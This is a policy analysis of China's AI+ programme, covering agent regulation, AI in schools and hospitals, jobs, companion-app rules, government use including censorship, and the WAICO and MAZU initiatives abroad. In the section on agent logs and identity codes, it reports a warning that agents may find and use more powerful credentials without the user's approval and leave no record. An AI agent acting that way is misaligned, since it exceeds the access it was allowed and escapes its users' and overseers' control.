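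Supervision varies with risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use AI agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. For entertainment and routine office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of app stores and other platforms. A booking agent does a routine errand but has access to a payment account, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the guidelines are mainly for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules before they start pilots.

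MIIT added firmer requirements for devices on 6 November 2026. Phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents must pass compatibility tests before they get a network licence, and must also be checked for fraud risks, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Each agent should have a unique identity code, which would make disputed orders easier to trace. Manufacturers that want to add or upgrade agents on devices already in use must first submit their plans to experts, Xinhua reported.

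MIIT also wants app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps, which would give every platform a formal way to refuse. If agents must respect a refusal, the platforms will have won much of the argument over dual authorisation.

Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a pact on AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Science and Technology Daily reported. They promised to build trust between systems, make agents work together, improve security and protect users. DoNews's *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) points out that the pact is not binding.

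Logs and identity codes help only if agents stay within the system that records them. According to 人民网's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), the China Industrial Internet Research Institute has warned of agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user and leave no record of approval. A user can hardly have the final say over such an action, and a court would struggle to establish who was responsible.

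### Learning

The State Council's directives on livelihoods cover work, learning and quality of life. For learning, it wants AI study partners and virtual teachers, and a shift from passing on knowledge to developing abilities. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry issued with four other bodies in April, turns this into tasks:

- Pupils: AI courses in primary and secondary schools, study partners that adapt to each child, and a digital record for every student.
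- Teachers: standards for AI skills, AI questions in qualifying exams, and tools that prepare lessons, mark homework and analyse what happens in class.
- Universities and vocational colleges: a basic AI course for all university students, and new or redesigned degrees and training programmes.
- Administration: an "education brain" that forecasts population and industrial change, and AI that writes, supervises and marks exams.

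The ministry also wants large models for ideological and political education, and better access to AI in rural schools and in the poorer central and western regions. Its goals for 2030 are AI education at every level of schooling and "deep integration" of AI with teaching. Unlike the goals in most AI+ plans, they contain no numbers.

The limits on AI in education are brief. Education models must pass a security review, schools need rules on which AI products and devices they allow, and officials are to prevent cheating, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and exam-oriented "rat races". Some of the tasks make these problems harder to avoid, because digital records and student profiles create more private information that could leak. Personal AI tutors could also intensify competition, since parents will probably use them for exam practice as long as exams decide who gets into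 good universities.

### Health

In health care, the State Council calls for AI health assistants that everyone can use, and for the "orderly" use of AI in assisted diagnosis, health management and insurance. In November 2025, the National Health Commission and four other bodies issued a plan for AI in health care. By 2030, they want AI to assist diagnosis and treatment at nearly all primary-care facilities, and larger hospitals to use it routinely on medical images. The guidelines on AI agents add uses such as drafting treatment plans, scheduling operations and explaining test results to patients.

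Doctors remain responsible for diagnosis. China's 2022 rules on online consultations forbid AI software from replacing doctors and ban automatically generated prescriptions.

Beijing Tiantan Hospital produces 400 to 500 head CT reports a day, and a radiologist needs 15 to 20 minutes to read each scan, 央视新闻 reported in September 2026. At that rate, 450 scans take about 130 hours. An AI agent now drafts each report in under a minute, with an overall accuracy of nearly 90%. Radiologists check every draft and correct anything the agent missed or described badly.

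If the accuracy figure is a share of reports, about 45 drafts a day contain a mistake, so the check is essential. The check also limits the time saved, because a radiologist has to look at the scan again to do it properly, and the one-minute figure covers only the drafting. Doctors who see mostly correct drafts may also check them less carefully.

Thorbecke noted that some Chinese medical researchers thought hospitals had adopted the DeepSeek model "too fast, too soon". She suspected that many institutions had done so to meet government performance indicators.

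The rest of the directive on quality of life, which also takes in sport and housing, is less detailed.

### Work

The State Council expects AI to create jobs and improve existing ones. It wants AI agents in positions that are dangerous or hard to fill, and training that helps people start businesses or find new work. It also calls for assessing employment risk, steering innovation towards areas that create many jobs, and reducing AI's impact on employment.

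Translators disagree about the sentence on AI and employment risk. In the Georgetown translation, the State Council calls for more use of AI in assessing employment risk, while in the version Sheehan quotes, it calls for assessing the employment risks of AI applications. The Chinese, 加强人工智能应用就业风险评估, fits Sheehan's version better, especially since the rest of the sentence is about reducing the impact on jobs. The State Council did not say who should make the assessments or what level of risk should stop a project.

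Sheehan called the sentence very significant because he had not seen such a high-level Chinese document directly address the risk of AI unemployment. Until recently, Chinese policy scholars had ranked this risk low among the dangers of AI. That began to change after taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis. Sheehan had also heard rumours that the NDRC was increasingly worried and had commissioned a major study.

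Most of the later measures help people adapt to AI. The Ministry of Education will assess how AI affects vocational training, adjust courses to match, and build a national platform that compares the supply of skills with demand. It is also adding AI to an existing programme of at least 1,000 short university specialisations and 1,000 vocational courses. The guidelines on agents propose using them for job services, training, labour disputes and the recovery of unpaid wages. Beijing also supports "one-person companies", which may create work for their founders but are designed to rely on agents instead of staff.

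Labour law offers employees some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's human resources bureau publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI. Arbitrators found his dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to make the change and could not pass the risk on to him. Self-employed drivers and graduates whom a company decides not to hire have no such protection.

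Reports of time saved are easier to find than figures on jobs. At a phone factory that 央视新闻 visited, engineers used to spend four hours adjusting the cameras that guide battery cover installation. An AI agent now recommends settings in two minutes, and 40% of the equipment across the factory's 260 workstations uses agents. The factory could use the saved time to switch phone models more often or could employ fewer engineers, and it is unclear from the time savings alone which will happen.

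### Companions

The State Council's aims conflict most clearly over companionship. It lists companionship apps among the services to develop, and wants to "fully exploit" AI's role in emotional comfort and companionship. Yet four months later, on 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for human-like AI services, partly out of concern about addiction to AI companions. The draft applied to services for the public in mainland China, but not to companies' internal tools or products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

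The CAC issued the final rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026 with four other agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT, which are also responsible for promoting AI+. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the agencies identified the risks as emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. CGTN (2026) reported that providers may not offer virtual companions or romantic partners to minors, and Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers that break the rules are liable. The final version is narrower than the draft. It covers services that provide sustained emotional interaction but not customer-service bots or productivity tools, according to *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* on the consultancy blog Tech Jacks Solutions.

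The two policies are formally compatible. Adults may still use AI companions, and the CAC official quoted by CGTN acknowledged the benefits of AI in education and elder care. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes the rules as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment itself and recommends that the United States also treat dependency as a risk for people of all ages.

Comfort and dependence are hard to separate. A companion that remembers a widower's stories, is always available and never loses patience may ease his loneliness, and for the same reasons he may stop calling his friends. The agents guidelines warn of emotional dependence among old people, one of the groups the State Council most wants AI to help. Companies have little reason to reduce this dependence if they earn more from users who stay longer. Setting an age limit is comparatively easy, but for adults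 the regulator has to judge whether a conversation is doing the user good.

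## AI in government and in international cooperation

The fifth action area, "AI+ governance capacity", covers the use of AI in government, such as responding to residents, monitoring bridges and predicting floods. The Opinions address rules for AI itself elsewhere, with domestic law and safety in clauses 13 and 14 and international rules in the sixth action area, global cooperation.

In clause 13, the State Council asks for better laws, regulations and ethical codes. It also wants to improve security assessments of AI services and the filing system, in which companies register their models or algorithms with the regulator. It promises to "advance legislative work" but does not announce a general AI law. Much of the clause is about money, including long-term investment, government purchasing and the risks that state investors take on AI.

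Clause 14 lists black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias among the risks. With a black-box model, nobody can trace how it reaches a result. Bias can arise, for instance, if a model learns from old decisions in which officials treated migrants worse than locals. The State Council wants regulators to assess such risks early, monitor them, prepare for emergencies and match the level of control to the type of use.

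According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), MIIT and nine other regulators published draft rules on the ethical management of AI on 22 August 2025, a day after the State Council finalised the Opinions. The draft covers AI activities that may endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order.

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety from accidents and security against enemies, and regulators also apply it to politics. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China has so far treated model safety mainly as regime security. It cites a safety benchmark from a think tank under MIIT that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims and history.

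### Three directives for governing with AI

The State Council's directive on cities and services covers smarter municipal infrastructure, AI for rural areas and AI in public tendering. City planners are to prepare for streets with self-driving cars and robots. Government offices are to identify what people need, offer services before people apply, and use AI at every stage of the paperwork.

The security directive is the broadest, covering workplace safety, disaster prevention, rescue, policing and national security. It calls for "public security early warning". The State Council also wants AI used online to identify information precisely, assess situations in advance and deal with risks in real time, which in practice includes censorship.

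The environmental directive calls for combining satellites, aircraft, ground stations and marine sensors to monitor air, water, soil and wildlife. It also calls for AI to predict and simulate changes as well as record them. For example, a model could estimate where polluted river water will be in six hours, so that a town downstream can close its intake. The State Council also wants AI to support the national carbon market, where companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide.

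### The guidelines on large models

In October 2025, about six weeks after the Opinions appeared, the CAC and the NDRC issued national rules for large models in government offices, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). They suggest 13 uses in four groups:

- Public services: answering questions, helping with applications, and matching people and companies to policies that could benefit them.
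- Social governance: inspecting infrastructure, supporting law enforcement and predicting market risks.
- Office work: drafting documents, finding information and assigning tasks.
- Decision support: disaster warning, emergency response, policy assessment and project reviews.

The agencies restrict models to a "supportive" role. For common tasks such as answering questions, departments should buy only market-tested products that the provider has filed with the regulator. Departments must warn users of a model's limits, label its output and keep secrets out of unclassified systems. County governments should generally use models from the level of government above them instead of building their own.

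The rules on human review are looser. The CAC and NDRC guidelines mention manual review alongside automatic filters and comparisons between several models, and let departments choose whichever suits the case. They don't specify which decisions only an official may make. Users can give feedback, but the guidelines provide no separate way to appeal an AI system's answer or recommendation.

### One resident's claim

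Suppose a warehouse worker in Shenzhen has broken her wrist, the city has already recognised it as a work injury, and she wants the insurance fund to pay her hospital bills. The table shows how a service handling her claim is supposed to work. It combines the national guidelines with two lists of planned uses from Shenzhen's city government, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）* and *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*. The last column follows from the "supportive" role of models.

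| Stage | What the AI system does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | recognises that she wants to claim medical costs and explains the rules | no decision |
| Application | fills in known details and helps her through the form | no decision |
| Routing | sorts the claim and suggests an office and a priority | corrects mistakes |
| Checking the bills | reads the invoices and flags treatments that seem unrelated to the injury | must decide about each flagged item |
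| Outcome | drafts the notice | must decide how much the fund pays |
| Follow-up | shows progress and collects feedback | must decide on any objection |

Shenzhen wants its service assistant to recognise at least 95% of requests and to answer more than 90% of questions accurately. That would still allow nearly one wrong answer in ten. If the assistant wrongly tells the worker that she can't claim, she may give up before any official sees her case. Mistakes in the early stages, which require no decision, can therefore do as much harm as mistakes in the later ones.

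The city's human resources bureau wants the bill-checking system to prevent losses to the insurance fund, which loses money when the system misses an unrelated treatment. But the worker loses money if the system wrongly flags a dental bill for a tooth she chipped in the same fall. Whatever the guidelines require, an official who accepts every flag without reading the file has left the decision to the model.

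### Hotlines, cameras and censorship

The clearest figure for faster services comes from Jinan, the capital of Shandong province. Chinese cities run 12345 hotlines for residents' questions and complaints, and Jinan's uses four AI agents to answer callers, assist operators, handle cases and analyse the results. Each operator now takes 160 calls a day, up from 90, according to an October 2025 newsletter from Peking University's Institute of Urban Governance. The figure comes from Inspur, the technology company that promotes the system and runs a joint laboratory with the institute. It also doesn't show whether the city solves more problems. If Jinan has no more repair crews than before, callers may get through sooner but wait just as long for repairs.

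Another limit is the small number of real calls in some hotline training data. Inspur turned 3,350 original records into 67,000 training records by balancing the categories and labelling the results. With 20 training records for every original, most must be variants of others, so a model may be trained on only a few real calls about unusual complaints.

Critics worry about what else governments can do with such systems, since a camera system that recognises a flooded underpass can be adapted to recognise a crowd. Changsha's data bureau has connected 922 video feeds and 127 algorithms for different situations, according to the same newsletter. The national guidelines recommend video analysis for monitoring gas pipes, bridges and drains, but also for spotting "anomalous behavior".

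Chinese provincial and local governments were already using large models before the Opinions. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by CAICT, the think tank that also produced the safety benchmark, lists more than 50 that they had deployed. In an introduction to its 2024 translation of the report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that many of these governments focused on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early. It concludes that the models probably strengthen state surveillance as well as public services. The list shows which models governments were using and what they wanted from them, but not how well the models worked.

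Protest prediction is harder to document. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, writes that the Party hopes to use AI to predict crime and protests, among other things, but she names no system that does so. Even the police would have trouble measuring such a system's accuracy, because if they act on a warning and no protest takes place, they can't tell whether they prevented one or the warning was false.

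The CAC and the NDRC explicitly require censorship. They tell departments to find and deal with "sensitive content" in user inputs and model outputs, and to decide which questions a model should refuse. They also want Party-controlled news media to help vet training data. A resident probably won't notice any of this when she asks about a form, but if she asks why the city demolished her street, she may get no answer. An automatic refusal would give her less to dispute than an explanation from a clerk.

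Arcesati also doubts that rigid government agencies with little technical knowledge can make good use of AI. The central government seems to share some of that concern. The guidelines warn against "digital formalism", which includes buying AI for show, building the same system twice, forcing staff to use it and asking people repeatedly for the same data. In Chongqing, for example, staff in one community often had to fill in nearly a hundred different forms. Inspur, whose slogan is a world without forms, has built an AI system there that lets staff report information by answering questions. The newsletter doesn't give the number of forms that remain.

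### AI as an international public good

The State Council calls for sharing AI as an "international public good" by opening up models, cooperating on computing power, data and talent, and helping the Global South develop its own capabilities. It also calls for a system of global AI governance with the United Nations as the main channel. Countries are to align their rules and technical standards and assess risks together.

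Economists call something a public good if nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. An open model comes close, because any number of countries can download a copy, but computing power doesn't, because a chip running one country's work can't run another's at the same time. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary server has. A poor country may be able to download a model of that size for free but still need someone else's data centre to run it.

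Open models also help Chinese diplomacy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where China launched its international AI organisation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without impressive models that people abroad already use. In November, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng again linked open-source AI to the aim of making AI a global public good, China Daily reported.

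### From action plans to WAICO

China had proposed much of this before the Opinions. In 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2024 a plan to build AI skills and capacity. At a conference in July 2025, Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a 13-point road map for international development and governance. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation there on 26 July. The Opinions followed a month later and made international AI cooperation a task for domestic ministries as well as diplomats.

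The NDRC and other departments issued a further plan on 17 July 2026. Its eight areas are data, computing power, ecosystems, use in industry, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) adds that China wants "trustworthy" cross-border data spaces in selected sectors. These are shared systems in which organisations can exchange or use data under agreed controls. China also promises affordable computing services in the plan, but neither article gives an amount.

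At the conference, President Xi Jinping pledged that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight per country if shared equally among the more than 130 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. That could help a weather service or a ministry, but would hardly affect a country's whole workforce.

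The organisation Li proposed is now the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

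By November WAICO had 38 founding members, but China was still working to make it operational. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement that month, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post based on a Foreign Ministry briefing. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, reported after the signing that WAICO's leadership was still unsettled.

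Each member has one vote in WAICO's council. Members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds majority, which would take 26 of 38 votes. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI, Anna Sytnik (2026) writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This excludes military AI, one of the hardest subjects for any global agreement.

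WAICO fits awkwardly with the directive to make the UN the main channel. It operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although its founding agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO would be consistent with the directive if it mainly handled training and technical projects and left common rules to the UN, but its stated purposes include global governance. Its members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and rules they agree among themselves would not bind the leading American AI companies.

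### MAZU

The best-developed example of Chinese AI assistance is MAZU, a weather-warning system from the China Meteorological Administration. It is named after a sea goddess who protects sailors, and the letters also stand for "Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal". China presents it as a contribution to the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative.

MAZU gives foreign weather services access to a cloud platform with Chinese satellite images, conventional forecasts and AI forecasts. Conventional forecasts use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI forecasts come from models that learn from past weather. MAZU also estimates consequences, such as which roads or crops a storm may damage. Some countries receive adapted versions. *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) reports that Jordan's version can issue warnings in Arabic,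 Djibouti's serves its port, and Pakistan's includes the country's own radar data. China has also built a box with computing, storage and a display so that weather services can run the system locally.

In July 2026, the full version of MAZU, China's AI weather warning system, was running in Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka, according to Peng's *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (2026). Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026) reported that by October the Meteorological Administration counted eight countries with the full system and more than 50 with cloud trials. The eighth is probably Nepal, which received a customised version in September after a deadly mudslide on its border with China. Xi has promised to help 30 countries use MAZU within five years.

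These counts mix different levels of use. In July, Liu wrote that the cloud version "supports users" in more than 40 countries, while Peng wrote that 40 countries had tested it. Sri Lanka was already on the July list, but the box China delivered there on 1 November was not due to enter service until the end of the year.

The most detailed account of a result comes from Papua New Guinea, which isn't among the countries with the full system. Forecasters there used the cloud platform when Tropical Cyclone Maila approached in April 2026. Ruben Wamuni of the national weather service told Liu that the AI model had correctly predicted changes in wind strength over Port Moresby and how heavy the rain would be. A Chinese report on the likely effects also saved his colleagues work.

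That is useful testimony from someone who had to issue forecasts, but it concerns one storm and appeared in Chinese state media. A proper test would compare MAZU's warnings with the old ones over many storms, counting hits, false alarms and the hours of notice people received. Global Times reports deliveries and trials but no such results. Pan Jinjun, the Meteorological Administration's chief engineer, acknowledges that AI models need to become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them. Extreme storms matter most, but they are rare, so the models have few examples to learn from.

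### Markets, standards and influence

China says it wants to narrow the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Wong and Fedasiuk see this as a commercial and political strategy. They argue that if developing countries adopt Chinese rules and standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell AI there, while American companies will face extra costs. They want the United States to take part in global AI governance and compete for influence, so they have reason to stress the threat. Their argument doesn't depend on WAICO achieving much, since they think China gains prestige even from initiatives with little substance. Arcesati similarly writes that Beijing sees AI as both a global public good and "the ultimate weapon in international competition".

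MAZU could serve both purposes. Better flood warnings protect people in Pakistan whatever China's motives are. But once forecasters have trained on a Chinese platform and connected their radar to it, switching suppliers becomes expensive, and the next contract may well go to a Chinese company. The local box reduces a country's dependence on Chinese cloud services, but not on Chinese satellites or software updates.

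Governments that have joined WAICO mostly talk about having a say. Ethiopia, a founding member that uses MAZU, said its membership reflects its commitment to AI and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks WAICO could become a leading institution. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026), Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, welcomes it as a move away from "unilateral governance". All three views appeared in Chinese state media, which have little reason to publish complaints from recipients.

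Sytnik, who sits on an expert council on Russia's role in the BRICS group of emerging economies, is more guarded about WAICO, although Russia is a founding member. She points out that most countries discuss the rules for AI, while a few control the models, computing power, data and standards. WAICO could help the Global South turn its numbers into technological strength, or it could extend China's influence. Equal votes in WAICO's council won't determine which happens, because they don't give members models or data centres of their own.
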